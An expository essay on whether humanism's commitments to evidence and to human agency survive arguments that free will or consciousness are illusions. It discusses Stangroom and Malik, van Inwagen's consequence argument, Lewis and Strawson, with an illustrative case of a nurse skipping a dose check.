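# Humanism and moral responsibility if free will and consciousness are illusions

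## What humanists affirm, and what free will and responsibility mean

Humanism is a non-religious outlook that relies on reason and evidence and puts human welfare, agency and responsibility at the centre of ethics. Humanists reject the supernatural and look to science to explain the world, including human beings. They also hold that people can think for themselves, choose how to live and answer for what they do.

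Some scientists and philosophers argue that the scientific picture leaves no room for people of that kind. They read the evidence as showing that free will is an illusion, and a few say the same of conscious experience. If they are right, a humanist who follows the evidence may have to give up part of what humanism affirms. How much depends on what "free will" and "responsible" mean, and both terms have several senses.

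### How "humanism" came to name an outlook

In *What Is Humanism?*, Andrew Copson (2015) traces the word "humanist" in English print to 1589, when it meant a student of ancient languages. "Humanism" came into English from German only in the nineteenth century. Historians used it for the Renaissance revival of classical learning, while other writers used it loosely for attitudes to life that left God out. The looser meaning became the usual one outside universities. In the early and middle twentieth century, people who held such views began to set them out systematically and to found organisations around them. The international umbrella body, Humanists International, dates from 1952 (Humanists International, 2022).

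Humanism has no founder or scripture. The closest it has to an official position is a series of declarations, which were presented as points of agreement, not as a creed. The first *Humanist Manifesto*, republished by the American Humanist Association, appeared in 1933 with thirty-four signatures, including that of the philosopher John Dewey. The signers still called their position "religious humanism". They rejected "the traditional dualism of mind and body" and granted that culture largely moulds the individual, but they ended by declaring that man "alone is responsible for the realization of the world of his dreams".

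Forty years later, the American Humanist Association's *Humanist Manifesto II*, written by Paul Kurtz and Edwin H. Wilson, comes closest to stating the present problem. It calls reason and intelligence "the most effective instruments that humankind possesses". Its fifth article says in one sentence that "science can account for the causes of behavior" and that "possibilities of individual freedom of choice exist" and should be increased. The manifesto does not explain how both claims could be true. But a freedom that society can increase sounds more like a matter of degree, something education and civil liberties enlarge, than a special power that human beings either have or lack.

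The later texts are shorter and no more explicit. The American Humanist Association's third manifesto, *Humanism and Its Aspirations* (2003), commits humanists to distinguishing "things as they are from things as we might wish" them to be, and to making informed choices within a "freedom consonant with responsibility". It calls the responsibility for our lives "ours and ours alone". The current international statement is Humanists International's *Declaration of Modern Humanism* (2022), also called the Amsterdam Declaration. It says the solutions to the world's problems lie in "human reason, and action", and that "a free person has duties to others".

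### Evidence and agency

All of these documents share two commitments. The first is to believe what observation and reasoning support, and to change your mind when they change. Copson even describes humanism as concerned more with how people decide what is true than with what they currently believe. This commitment makes it hard for a humanist to rule out any finding about the brain in advance.

The other commitment is to human agency and worth. Copson quotes a minimum definition that humanist organisations in more than forty countries have accepted, under which human beings have the "right and responsibility to give meaning and shape to their ...". Humanists UK offers a plainer version in Understanding Humanism's *Definitions of humanism*, in which people "can act to give their own lives meaning" in a universe with no discernible purpose. Both definitions presuppose that people act and that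 their actions are in some sense up to them, but neither specifies in what sense.

Individual humanists have filled that gap in different ways. The American philosopher Corliss Lamont made free will part of humanism itself. The fourth of the ten central propositions in *The Philosophy of Humanism* sets humanism "in opposition to all theories of universal determinism" and credits human beings with "genuine freedom of creative choice". Lamont accepted that the past conditions what people do but denied that it determines their actions. He argued that a car's engine, brakes and steering work deterministically, while the driver decides where to go. A determinist will reply that the driver's brain is a mechanism too, and the car example gives no reason to think otherwise. Lamont's tenth proposition requires humanists to keep questioning basic assumptions, including humanism's own, so the fourth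 is open to revision.

Similarly, Copson quotes the writer Kenan Malik, who says that humans are "both inside nature and outside of it" because they have purposes and can shape their own fate. According to a footnote, some humanists, such as the science writer Matt Ridley and the chemist Peter Atkins, would resist this phrasing because they think natural science can give a full account of human beings. So the libertarian freedom Lamont defended is one humanist's reading of the commitment to agency, and the declarations do not require it.

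### Determinism and fatalism

In an invented case, a nurse near the end of her shift has one more injection to give. Ward rules require her to check the dose against the prescription first, which takes a few minutes. She knows the rule and its purpose, and nobody is threatening or hurrying her. She skips the check because she wants to leave early. The dose is wrong and harms the patient.

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, treats this as a claim about logical entailment. A world is deterministic if its exact state at a given time, together with the laws of nature, entails its exact state at every later time. In such a world, the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws, entailed that this nurse would skip this check.

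That sounds alarming partly because the chosen date is so distant. Hoefer gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer because he is thirsty and the football is on. These immediate causes look like Ted's reasons, while the state of the world in 1900 seems to have nothing to do with him. Likewise, the nurse's wish to get home was her own, whatever produced it.

Fatalism, unlike determinism, holds that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does, usually because a god or some purpose in the universe guarantees them. If the patient was fated to come to harm, the harm would have come even if the nurse had checked the dose. In a deterministic world, a check would still have caught the error, and the harm happened because she decided to skip it. Someone who concludes that checking is pointless because everything is determined has confused determinism with fatalism.

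Determinism is also distinct from predictability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore calculate the whole future. Hoefer reports later mathematical work showing that no such intellect could exist inside a world like ours. Tiny differences in starting conditions can also make even modest forecasts fail. The nurse's colleagues may be unable to predict her actions in a deterministic world, or may know her well enough to predict them in a world that is not deterministic.

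Hoefer finds no agreement on whether determinism is true, or even on whether anyone could know. Many physicists and philosophers take quantum mechanics as evidence against it, but the interpretation of the theory remains open. The answer may matter less than it seems. Hoefer imagines a world that is deterministic except that, once in a thousand years, a few particles appear from nowhere somewhere in a vast region of space. Determinism is strictly false in that world, but that would not reassure anyone worried about free will. The philosopher Ted Honderich makes the related point that, in our own world, chance among particles may leave the workings of brains and people's choices as determined as ever.

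### What "responsible" can mean

Like the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, this section sets aside two everyday uses of the word "responsibility." One refers to an obligation, such as a nurse's responsibility to check a dose, which she has before she does anything wrong. The other refers to causing something. A person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but she may not be to blame if she had no reason to expect it. A nurse who skips the check is in a different position, because she knows what it is meant to prevent.

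The remaining question is how she relates to her own act. Many philosophers, though not all, divide this question into three. One part is *attributability*, which applies when the act expresses the person. Skipping the check shows something about this nurse, perhaps that she is careless or that she put her evening ahead of her patient. Some philosophers hold that such a judgement can fit whether or not she could have acted differently.

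*Answerability* means that others may ask the person to justify what she did. The ward manager can ask "Why did you skip it?" and "Did you think that was all right?" because the nurse can weigh reasons and used that ability when she acted. If her answers are poor, the manager can ask for an apology and a change of habits.

*Accountability*, in the sense that dominates the free will debate, means that the person deserves praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) takes blame to involve resentment and indignation, and the rebukes and cold shoulders they lead to. The philosopher Derk Pereboom calls this kind of desert *basic desert*. The nurse deserves blame in this sense "just because she has performed the action", understanding that it was wrong, whether or not blaming her would do any good. Basic desert gives others a strong reason to blame her, but other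 considerations can outweigh it. Her patient might forgive her without thinking that she deserved forgiveness.

Gregg Caruso's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes a thought experiment in which an all-knowing judge hands out rewards and punishments after death. Nothing this judge does can deter anyone, reform anyone or protect a future patient. If he would still be right to treat the nurse a little worse than a colleague who always made the check, she has basic desert. If not, any good reason for punishing her must depend on its future effects.

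The humanist declarations are fairly modest compared with this list. They mostly use "responsibility" to mean obligations to other people, or the task of taking charge of our lives because no god will do it for us. Caruso cites the philosopher Bruce Waller, who calls this second kind "take-charge responsibility" and thinks people can have it without deserving blame. Kurtz and Wilson made the strongest statement, that "humans are responsible for what we are or will become". In context, this means that humanity will get no help from a god, though taken literally it would mean that people make their own characters. None of the four texts asserts that wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

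### Three positions on free will

Free will is a kind of control over one's choices and actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two ideas recur in accounts of it: a free agent can choose otherwise, and she is the source of what she does. Many philosophers define free will as whatever control a person needs to be morally responsible. They disagree about what that control is and whether anyone has it.

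*Libertarian free will*, which is unrelated to political libertarianism, is free choice that requires determinism to be false. The agent could have chosen otherwise with the past and the laws of nature unchanged. A libertarian therefore asks whether the nurse could still have decided to make the check if everything before her decision had been exactly the same, including her tiredness, her character and the state of every cell in her brain. If she could, the libertarian also asks whether she settled the matter herself or it just happened to go one way. In a deterministic world she could not have decided differently under those conditions, so a libertarian would have to say she did not act freely.

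*Compatibilism* is the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Its defenders go back to the Stoics. Thomas Hobbes and other early modern compatibilists argued that the opposite of freedom is constraint, such as a locked door, and that an action isn't constrained just because it has causes. On their analysis, the nurse could have done otherwise if she *would* have done otherwise had she chosen to. She easily meets this condition, since nothing blocked her access to the prescription chart.

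However, the test is too easy to pass. The encyclopedia's counterexample is Luke, whose agoraphobia makes him unable even to choose to go outside. It may still be true that he would go out if he chose to, because he could make that choice only if his phobia had eased. Luke therefore passes the old test, although he plainly lacks the ability to go outside. A compatibilist today also needs to ask whether the nurse was in a condition to see why the check mattered and to act on that reason, or whether something such as exhaustion or panic put the right choice out of her reach.

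*Free will scepticism* is the view that nobody has the control over action needed for basic desert, whether or not determinism is true. Caruso, Shaw and Pereboom, in *Free Will Skepticism in Law and Society*, define a family of views this way, by the kind of desert they put in doubt. Older sceptics, called hard determinists, based their case on determinism. Most later sceptics think that chance would not give people the necessary control either. A sceptic asks where the nurse's impatience and her habit of giving in to it came from, and whether she ever had control over them. If they ultimately came from genes, upbringing and luck, the sceptic sees no fair basis for making her suffer simply because of what she did. The sceptic can still call the act wrong and regard it as hers. The hospital could also question her about it and stop her giving injections until she had retrained, to protect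 future patients.

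## The argument that science threatens humanism

In *There is Something Wrong With Humanism*, an article on the website Butterflies and Wheels, Jeremy Stangroom argues that humanists cannot be sure of both their commitment to evidence and their commitment to human agency. Stangroom writes as a secular critic and does not claim that anyone has disproved free will. He objects that humanists believe in human agency more firmly than the evidence allows, and that this tempts them to reject science they dislike.

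### Stangroom's argument

Humanism is an awkward target, Stangroom admits, because the word is loose and humanists tend to disown whichever idea a critic attacks. If it means only a rational, human-centred atheism, a secular reader has little to complain about. So he begins with what humanists add to atheism, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanists affirm a cluster of ideas about human beings. People are free, rational agents, they are in various ways the source of morality, their dignity and flourishing matter, and they share bonds that cross biological, social and geographical boundaries. Someone with no sympathy for any of this is arguably not a humanist.
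2. Humanists also say that every claim to truth must face rational investigation.
3. Scientists look for reductive, causal explanations, which account for a thing by the workings of its parts. When they turn to consciousness, will and agency, they may find that these are purely physical, or that nothing of the kind exists.
4. It is too early to rule out either result.
5. A humanist who asserts that people are conscious, free agents therefore goes beyond the evidence. A humanist who declares reductive explanation off limits, in order to keep the belief, lets ideology settle a scientific question.

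Stangroom mentions Benjamin Libet's experiments, which seemed to show the brain preparing a movement before the person was aware of intending it. He grants that they are controversial, and rests his argument on the possibility of such results rather than on the experiments themselves. He quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who asks non-religious readers what they suppose they are "if not a robot, albeit a very complicated one". Stangroom replies that complicated robots may or may not have consciousness and free will, and he thinks it takes a leap of faith to rule out the possibility that they don't.

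### The Lysenko comparison

Stangroom uses the Soviet Union to show what can happen when people choose scientific theories for ideological reasons. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko taught that organisms can inherit characteristics their parents acquired during life. His theory dominated Soviet genetics in the 1940s, although biologists already understood Gregor Mendel's principles of heredity. Stangroom attributes its success to politics. If children inherit what their parents have acquired, a better society will produce better people, and mankind seems perfectible. Mendel's genetics seemed to clash with Friedrich Engels's dialectical materialism. The dominance of Lysenko's theory was disastrous for many Soviet scientists and arguably for Soviet farming.

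Stangroom asks whether humanists, on a smaller scale, also judge theories by how well the theories suit their outlook. His one example is an essay by Kenan Malik, the writer who described humans as both inside nature and outside it. One essay is weak evidence that humanists tend to do this.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that Lysenko's supporters rejected Mendelian genetics, which had strong evidence behind it, whereas Malik rejects a forecast that nobody has established, which is that natural science will one day explain the human mind completely. The comparison would fit a humanist who rejected a well-supported finding about how people make decisions because it was demeaning.

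### Malik on objects and subjects

Malik's essay *Materialism, Mechanism and the Human Mind*, which Stangroom attacks, appeared in the British magazine New Humanist in autumn 2001. Like his readers, Malik rejects the supernatural, but he disputes a conclusion many of them draw from this, that the human mind is just a more sophisticated animal mind or machine.

Malik starts with the success of modern science. People once saw purposes and desires everywhere in nature, and scientists made progress by treating nature as mindless. On this view stones, plants and (Malik says) animals are *objects* on which natural forces act. Human beings are also objects, governed by the laws of physics and biology, but they are *subjects* too, conscious beings with purposes who can to some extent shape their own fate. A scientist who studies human beings is both the investigator and the thing investigated, a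 problem that does not arise when studying stones.

Malik's main evidence is that humans have a history. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago, and chimpanzee behaviour has barely changed since. Humans learn from earlier generations and improve on their work, whereas a beaver does not wonder whether there is a better way to build a dam. Humans also ask questions that have nothing to do with survival, and have worked out the structure of DNA even though their ancestors never needed to know it.

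Malik gives a better example in Prospect's *Human conditions* (2002), a review of books by the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher John Gray. Pinker attributes our revulsion at slavery to human nature, since nobody likes being a slave. But for most of history people thought slavery was natural, and widespread revulsion is only about two hundred years old. Human nature can hardly have changed that much in two centuries, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Malik attributes the change to Enlightenment ideas, the economic needs of capitalism and the struggles of the enslaved themselves.

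How can a materialist say that people are partly outside nature? Malik answers by separating three claims that all go by the name of materialism:

- Physical matter is the only stuff that exists.
- Nothing that happens needs a supernatural or divine explanation.
- The explanations of natural science are enough for everything, including minds and societies.

Malik does not dispute the claims about matter and the supernatural, but he thinks the claim about natural science, which he calls "mechanism", is false. These positions are consistent. The abolition of slavery involved only physical people and things, but a physicist who tracked every particle would still not have explained why it happened. Stangroom is therefore wrong to read Malik as saying that agency is real but non-physical.

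Malik's case against mechanism is weaker than his definition of it. He compares mechanistic thinkers to the drunk who drops his keys in the gutter but looks for them under a distant lamp-post because that is where the light is. The comparison assumes that mechanistic thinkers are looking in the wrong place, which is the point in dispute. He also argues that scientific methods are not enough to explain beings with a point of view, because scientists developed them for things without one. But a method's origin does not determine what it can explain. Malik makes much the same point in *Prospect*, where he accuses Gray of thinking that humans must be limited like other animals because they began as animals.

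Malik sets aside evidence from other primates on the grounds that they lack reason and language, and a reviewer in The Spectator (2000) objected to this. The reviewer argues that if chimpanzees and humans both engage in tribal violence, studying chimpanzees may help us control human violence, even if it doesn't fully explain it.

The essay's second thesis is that mechanistic views have become popular because of pessimism about humanity after the horrors of the twentieth century, not because of scientific advances. Even if that is right, it doesn't show whether mechanism is true. Malik and Stangroom each suspect the other side of believing what suits its mood, but neither suspicion helps to decide whether people are free agents.

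### Malik's reply

Malik answered with *There is Nothing Wrong With Humanism*, which a blogger quotes at length in Philocrites' *Humanism vs. science?*. He says that Stangroom, not he, assumes a mechanistic explanation of agency would expose it as an illusion. Malik himself thinks consciousness, agency and free will are neither illusions nor beyond science, but "cannot be fully explained by the precepts of natural science". The word "natural" matters because he counts the study of history and society as part of a rational, scientific understanding of people.

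Malik also distinguishes an older naturalism from a newer one. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, a naturalist was someone who explained events without appeal to the divine, and Malik is happy to be one. More recently, naturalism has come to mean the view that natural science can explain everything. He thinks this view confuses the physical world with the real world. He repeated the point twenty years later in *Why human agency matters* (Malik, 2021), citing the philosopher Mary Midgley's examples that toothache is as real as teeth and a debt is as real as the house it paid for.

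The debt is a good example. A chemist could analyse every molecule of a mortgage contract without learning who owes what to whom, because that depends on banks, courts and promises. This supports Malik's claim that some real things call for other kinds of explanation. It does not support his stronger claim that human beings find ways of "breaking the constraints" of physical and biological laws, because a debt breaks no physical law. People who build aircraft also rely on the laws of physics to make them fly.

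His charge against Stangroom is not entirely fair, since Stangroom allows that a complicated robot might have agency. But Stangroom also lists the discovery that consciousness and will are just physical among the results that should worry a humanist. That discovery would be worrying only if physical agency were not real agency, and Stangroom gives no argument that it isn't.

### What kind of freedom is at stake

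Stangroom says only that humanism "might" require free will, and he does not say which kind. If he means libertarian free will, a science that supported determinism would contradict it. Corliss Lamont would then have to revise his list of humanism's central propositions, which included the rejection of determinism, but the official declarations do not reject determinism.

For a nurse to be morally responsible for skipping a dose check, she must have been able to understand the rule, weigh it against her wish to leave early, and act on the result. Determinism does not take away these ordinary abilities. Evidence that such weighing never affects what people do would show that people lack them, and would seriously undermine humanism. But this is a much more specific claim than that actions have causes or that minds depend on brains.

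Some philosophers would say that morality needs more than ordinary agency. An essay in New Humanist describes Immanuel Kant's fear that a deterministic universe would have no morality or responsibility in it. Baruch Spinoza, by contrast, thought that people believe they are free because they are aware of their desires but ignorant of what caused them. He compared them to a falling stone that, if it could speak, would insist that it moved of its own accord. Anyone who clings to this belief against reason, he thought, fails as a philosopher. Stangroom's argument is alarming only to humanists who agree with Kant about what morality needs.

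The other ideas in Stangroom's cluster are less vulnerable to scientific findings. The claim that human flourishing matters is a value judgement, and no brain recording could show it to be false. The Philocrites blogger makes a related point, that societies rightly use standards such as human rights to decide what to do with scientific research. That is true, but it doesn't answer Stangroom's complaint, which is about which theories people accept. Respect for rights can be a reason not to run an experiment, but not a reason to believe it would have had a particular result.

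### Explaining and explaining away

Scientists sometimes explain a thing and sometimes explain it away, by showing that it does not exist. People still believed in lightning after scientists found that it is an electrical discharge, because the discharge does everything they had seen lightning do. But when physicians traced epileptic seizures to the brain, people stopped believing in the demons that were supposed to cause the seizures, because nothing in the brain is much like a demon.

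Suppose neuroscientists could follow every step of the nurse's decision. They might find that her brain registered the rule, compared it with her wish to go home, and settled on leaving because the wish was stronger. This would explain how she made her choice. Or they might find that she made no comparison and invented her reasons afterwards, so those reasons played no part in her choice. Stangroom treats both discoveries as threats. But a physical account of how the nurse compared her reasons does not threaten a humanist who needs only ordinary agency, although a libertarian would require more than this kind of agency.

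The philosopher Christian List defends the reality of agency along these lines in Scientific American's *Free Will Is Real*. He looks for choice at the level of psychology and compares it to institutions in economics. He holds that agency *supervenes* on the physical, which means roughly that people's choices cannot differ without some physical difference. But he denies that agency reduces to the physical, because nobody could make sense of human behaviour by following molecules and cells. An eliminative materialist, who expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs and desires altogether, can reply that a concept we cannot do without today may still be a mistake. For now, though, we have nothing to replace it with, and scientists in other fields readily accept things that their best explanations require.

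People can assume that physical means unreal without stating it. In The Irish Times' *Mind and matter*, a scientist describes strict materialists as reasoning that non-material thoughts could not have material effects, so the experience of free will must be an illusion. But strict materialists don't believe in non-material thoughts. If thoughts are brain processes, materialists still have to show how what a person thinks affects what she does, which is difficult, but they have no reason to start by declaring thoughts unreal.

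A similar caution applies to consciousness. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, defends the view that experience lacks the special felt properties philosophers usually ascribe to it. He says this view offers a different account of what consciousness is, without denying that it exists or that it can have ethical value. Not everyone accepts that reading, but people who call some feature of consciousness an illusion do not necessarily think there is nobody to care about.

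### Possibility and faith

Stangroom is right that nobody can yet rule out the possibility that people lack free will and agency. But it does not follow, as his conclusion requires, that asserting that people have them is not rationally justified. A ward manager can reasonably believe that a prescription chart is accurate while knowing that charts sometimes contain errors. If a belief counted as faith whenever future evidence might overturn it, most of science would be faith too.

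Refusing to admit that belief in human agency could be wrong would be something like faith. Stangroom can fairly complain about a humanist who says that no discovery could ever count against human agency, or who says in advance that natural science must fail to explain it. But a humanist can say that people appear to act for reasons, that a great deal of everyday evidence supports this view, and that the view should change if better evidence turns up.

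To support his case, Stangroom quotes Paul Kurtz and Edwin Wilson's 1973 manifesto, which describes humanist affirmations as "but an expression of a living and growing faith". As he quotes it, "but" seems to mean "merely", whereas Kurtz and Wilson wrote that the affirmations are not a final creed or dogma but an expression of a faith that can grow. Their use of the word "faith" invites the criticism, but they were promising to revise their views.

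In *What Is Science For?*, the philosopher of science Chakravartty (2025) surveys how large humanist organisations describe themselves and finds that humanists defer to science when it conflicts with a supernatural account. If cosmologists put the age of the universe at more than 13 billion years and a scripture suggests about 6,000, a humanist sides with the cosmologists. Stangroom is right that a humanist who exempted free will from this rule would be applying a double standard.

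However, Chakravartty distinguishes science from *scientism*, an excessive confidence in what scientists know and in how many questions science can settle alone. Humanists value reason as well as science, and he sees nothing in humanism that requires all reasoning to be scientific. Psychologists and anthropologists can add to our understanding of value and morality, but he calls the claim that they will one day explain both completely a promissory note at best. A humanist can accept every established scientific result without accepting that claim.

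Richard Norman, a British philosopher, takes a similar middle position in *On Humanism* (2004). He draws on science to argue against religion, but he does not treat natural science as the only way to understand people. Norman calls the alliance of humanism and science "a central strand in the humanist tradition". Another chapter in the same volume as Chakravartty's essay disputes that this is true of humanism in general, because some humanists have been ambivalent or hostile towards science.

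The same chapter describes a strand of Renaissance humanism that stressed how weak human powers of knowledge are. The French essayist Michel de Montaigne recommended a fear of making judgements. A humanist like Montaigne would not be shocked to learn that people often misunderstand their own motives. Such findings damage a flattering picture of human reason, but a humanist does not need to hold that picture.

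### What other writers make of the conflict

Several writers who agree on little else suspect that humans could not be free if they were entirely part of nature. They disagree about whether to reject that view of humans or the belief in free will.

In *Straw Dogs*, John Gray rejects humanism, arguing that humanists have never accepted Darwin's teaching that humans are animals. Nobody expects whales or gorillas to become masters of their destinies, and Gray sees no reason to expect it of humans. Malik, in *Ignorance, Dishonesty and John Gray*, quotes passages in which Gray calls our acts "end points in long sequences of unconscious responses" and says that the freest human being never has to choose. Gray thinks people who struggle to change the world are consoling themselves for a truth they cannot bear. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has reached a much wider readership with a related challenge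 to the idea of the free individual.

Gray's comparison with whales proves little. Humans are animals, but that does not determine what they can do, and the abolition of slavery suggests that they can change their own institutions. Malik adds that if evolution has made our minds as unreliable as Gray says, we have no reason to trust Gray's argument either. Someone can also agree with Gray about free will without sharing his pessimism. Gregg Caruso and Derk Pereboom doubt that anyone deserves blame in the basic sense, so they want to change how societies punish.

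Some religious critics reject materialism instead. An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2025) says, in a phrase borrowed from the theologian David Bentley Hart, that only "pure magical thinking" could reconcile denying free will with telling people how to act. It also cites the materialist philosopher Alexander Rosenberg, who writes that science has to be nihilistic about morality. Rosenberg argues that if physical facts fix all the facts, there is no room for independent norms or values.

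A humanist does not have to believe that norms exist independently of human life. A nurse, for example, should check a dose because a wrong one could harm her patient and because she is able to understand this. Neither reason is supernatural, though philosophers can dispute whether the two are enough for a moral obligation. Belief in God also does not by itself explain how a choice could be free of prior causes without being a matter of chance.

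VoegelinView's *In Defense of Gray* argues that Gray's attack on humanism makes him a greater threat to contemporary Christianity than the well-known atheists are, because neither Christianity nor atheism can survive the death of humanism. Leon Kass, an American bioethicist who worries that science cannot keep us from losing our souls, claims the word "humanism" for his own view in *A Truer Humanism*, a reply to a critic.

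Raymond Tallis, an atheist who did neuroscience research, wants to keep humanism and give up what he calls "biologism". In *New Humanist* he complains that many secular humanists look only to biology to understand people. He thinks they make two mistakes. One, "Neuromania", is to identify consciousness with brain activity, and the other, "Darwinitis", is to suppose that evolution explains what people are like today as well as where the species came from. Tallis accepts Darwin's theory and rejects the idea of a separate soul. He thinks a brain is necessary for every experience but not sufficient.

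Tallis's main argument concerns appearances. A rock looks different from the front, from above and from far away, and none of these views is how the rock looks in itself. Matter has an appearance only *to* someone. Since the brain is a piece of matter, Tallis says, it would take magic for it to make other things appear. This shows how hard consciousness is to explain. But our not knowing how matter could produce an appearance doesn't prove that it can't, and Tallis offers little further argument that it can't.

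The Swedish philosopher Pär Segerdahl objects in *Minding our language* (2013) that Tallis describes animals in crude mechanical terms and humans in fantastically elevated ones, and that this careless language creates much of the gulf between them. *The Future of Humanism*, a review in The Philosopher, suggests that Tallis equates naturalism with its most reductive form, though other philosophers call themselves naturalists without reducing people to physics or biology.

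In *The Ontology of Freedom*, Tartaglia points out that Tallis calls himself a compatibilist but is an incompatibilist in the usual philosophical sense. Tartaglia finds two main arguments in Tallis's book on freedom and thinks that neither can establish its conclusion alone. Tallis's advice to fellow atheists to stay agnostic about what the world is ultimately made of may be easier to defend, but it fits poorly with his confidence that a brain could not be enough for a mind.

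## The arguments that free will is an illusion

A writer who calls free will an illusion may mean that nobody has it, just as there is no water where a driver sees it on a hot road. The writer may instead mean that people have free will but misunderstand what it is, just as people watching a sunset see a real event, though the sun is not moving around the earth as it seems to be. Or the writer may mean that the idea makes no sense, like the idea of a largest number, which can't exist because every number has a larger one after it. In that last case, nobody would need to study the brain to refute free will.

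When Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and the author of *Free Will* (2012), calls free will an illusion, he mostly means that the idea makes no sense. In *The Marionette's Lament*, Harris (2014) writes that libertarian free will "makes no scientific or logical sense". He does not deny that people think, make efforts and reason. He also thinks that even the feeling of free will disappears if you watch your own thoughts closely enough, whereas a sunset looks the same after you learn astronomy.

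The biologist Robert Sapolsky argues that nobody has free will. In his 2023 book *Determined*, as quoted in a review by Fischer, he asks for a neuron that is "a causeless cause", or a brain that produces behaviour independently of its biological past. He says anyone who finds one will have demonstrated free will. So he thinks the idea of free will is clear enough to test, and that it fails the test.

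### The consequence argument

The best-known argument that determinism rules out free will comes from the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen. He argues that nobody has any say over what happened before there were people, or over the laws of nature. If determinism is true, everything people do follows from that past and those laws, so nobody has any say over what people do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) gives van Inwagen's formal version. He uses an operator, N, where N*p* means that *p* is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. He adds two rules:

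- **Alpha:** if *p* is logically necessary, then N*p*. For example, no one has a choice about whether two and two make four.
- **Beta:** if N*p*, and N(if *p* then *q*), then N*q*. Suppose no one has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether life on earth ends if it does. Then no one has a choice about whether life on earth ends.

Let H be a full description of the world at some time before people existed, and let L be all the laws of nature. Let P be the fact that the nurse in the earlier example skipped the dose check. The symbol □ means "it is logically necessary that", and the arrow means "if … then".

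1. □((H and L) → P). This is what determinism means.
2. □(H → (L → P)). This restates step 1.
3. N(H → (L → P)). This follows from step 2 by Alpha.
4. NH. No one has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → P). This follows from steps 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. No one has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NP. By Beta again, no one had a choice about whether the nurse skipped the check.

P could be any true statement, so the same steps would show that in a deterministic world no one ever has a choice about anything. Van Inwagen accepts that the nurse's omission was not logically necessary, since the past and the laws could have been different. He needs only the claim that no one could do anything about the past or the laws, and a rule that extends this lack of choice to the present.

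That rule, Beta, turned out to be faulty. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson described a fair coin that nobody tosses, although someone could have. No one has a choice about its not landing heads, because no one can make a fair coin land heads. For the same reason, no one has a choice about its not landing tails. Alpha and two uses of Beta then imply that no one has a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But someone did have a choice about that, because they could have tossed the coin.

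Van Inwagen conceded the point and redefined the operator to mean that no one can do anything such that, if she did it, *p* *might* be false. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because it might have landed heads if someone had tossed it. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield proposed a different repair, which uses the single premise that no one has a choice about the past and the laws together. Together these logically entail what the nurse did, so no one has a choice about that either. The idea behind the original rule therefore survived McKay and Johnson's objection.

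### Lewis on breaking the laws

David Lewis, another American philosopher, made a more serious objection. Suppose determinism is true and the nurse skipped the check but was able to do it. If she had done it, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different. A compatibilist then seems to have to say that she was able to change the past or break a law of nature, which is absurd.

Lewis replied that this confuses two kinds of ability. In the weak sense, the nurse could have done something such that, if she had done it, the laws would have been slightly different. In the strong sense, she could have done something that would have caused the laws to be different. A compatibilist has to accept only the weak claim. To work out what would have happened if she had checked the dose, Lewis imagines a world just like ours until shortly before her decision, when a tiny departure from our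 laws lets her brain take the other course. Because the departure comes before she decides to look at the chart, her decision does not cause it.

Šuster explains in *Arguing about Free Will* that the formal argument fails on either sense of ability. If having a choice about the laws requires only the weak ability, step 6 is false. If it requires the strong ability, step 6 is true but Beta is invalid, because the nurse could have checked the dose without being able to change any law.

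Helen Beebee, who sympathises with Lewis, agrees in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* that free action in a deterministic world would not require miracles. But she thinks his own view of what laws are leaves him unable to rule out that people can perform miracles. She proposes explaining abilities, broadly, by what a person would do if certain conditions held. Incompatibilists tend to reject such conditional accounts, and the earlier case of Luke's agoraphobia shows what is wrong with the simplest of them. *No easy compatibilism* argues that several newer theories, including Christian List's, also implicitly give up the assumption that the past or the laws are fixed.

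Lewis shows that compatibilists do not have to claim that anyone has magical powers. They do have to say that the nurse was able to do something she would have done only if the past or the laws of nature had been a little different. Incompatibilists find that hard to believe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that this reaction is reasonable. Both sides agree that the past and the laws limit what people can do. They disagree about whether this is only because we cannot affect the past or the laws, or because we can never do anything that would require them to be different.

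Van Inwagen's conclusion concerns only the freedom to do otherwise. Fischer, a compatibilist, thinks moral responsibility does not require this freedom. On his view, the nurse's responsibility depends on how she actually came to skip the check, so van Inwagen's conclusion, even if true, would not be enough to excuse her.

### Strawson's Basic Argument

The British philosopher Galen Strawson argues that no one can be ultimately responsible for anything, whether or not determinism is true. His *Basic Argument* is a regress, and applied to the nurse it runs roughly like this:

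1. When the nurse acts for a reason, she does what she does because of the way she is, including what she wants and how much weight she gives to different things.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for the way she is, at least in the respects that led to the act.
3. To be ultimately responsible for the way she is, she must have chosen to make herself that way.
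4. But when she made that choice, she already had wants and priorities, and she chose as she did because of them.
5. So she must also be ultimately responsible for those, which requires a still earlier choice, and so on without end.
6. No one can have made an endless series of choices. Therefore no one is ultimately responsible for what they do.

Chance does not stop the regress. If a random event in infancy made the nurse impatient, she did not choose that event either. Her ability as an adult to work on her character does not stop it, because her willingness to do so also had earlier causes. Harris similarly argues that when a four-year-old begins to control herself, and to what extent, depends on causes that have nothing to do with her freedom.

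The premise to question is step 2, that a person can be responsible for what she does only if she is responsible for the way she is. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts that people do not create themselves, but in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017) he says that only a god could meet this demand, and that failing to meet it is "not a moral blemish". Someone lucky enough to have a normal upbringing learns that she has a duty to maintain and improve her moral abilities. If she does so, she can take some credit for the result, even though her start was a matter of luck.

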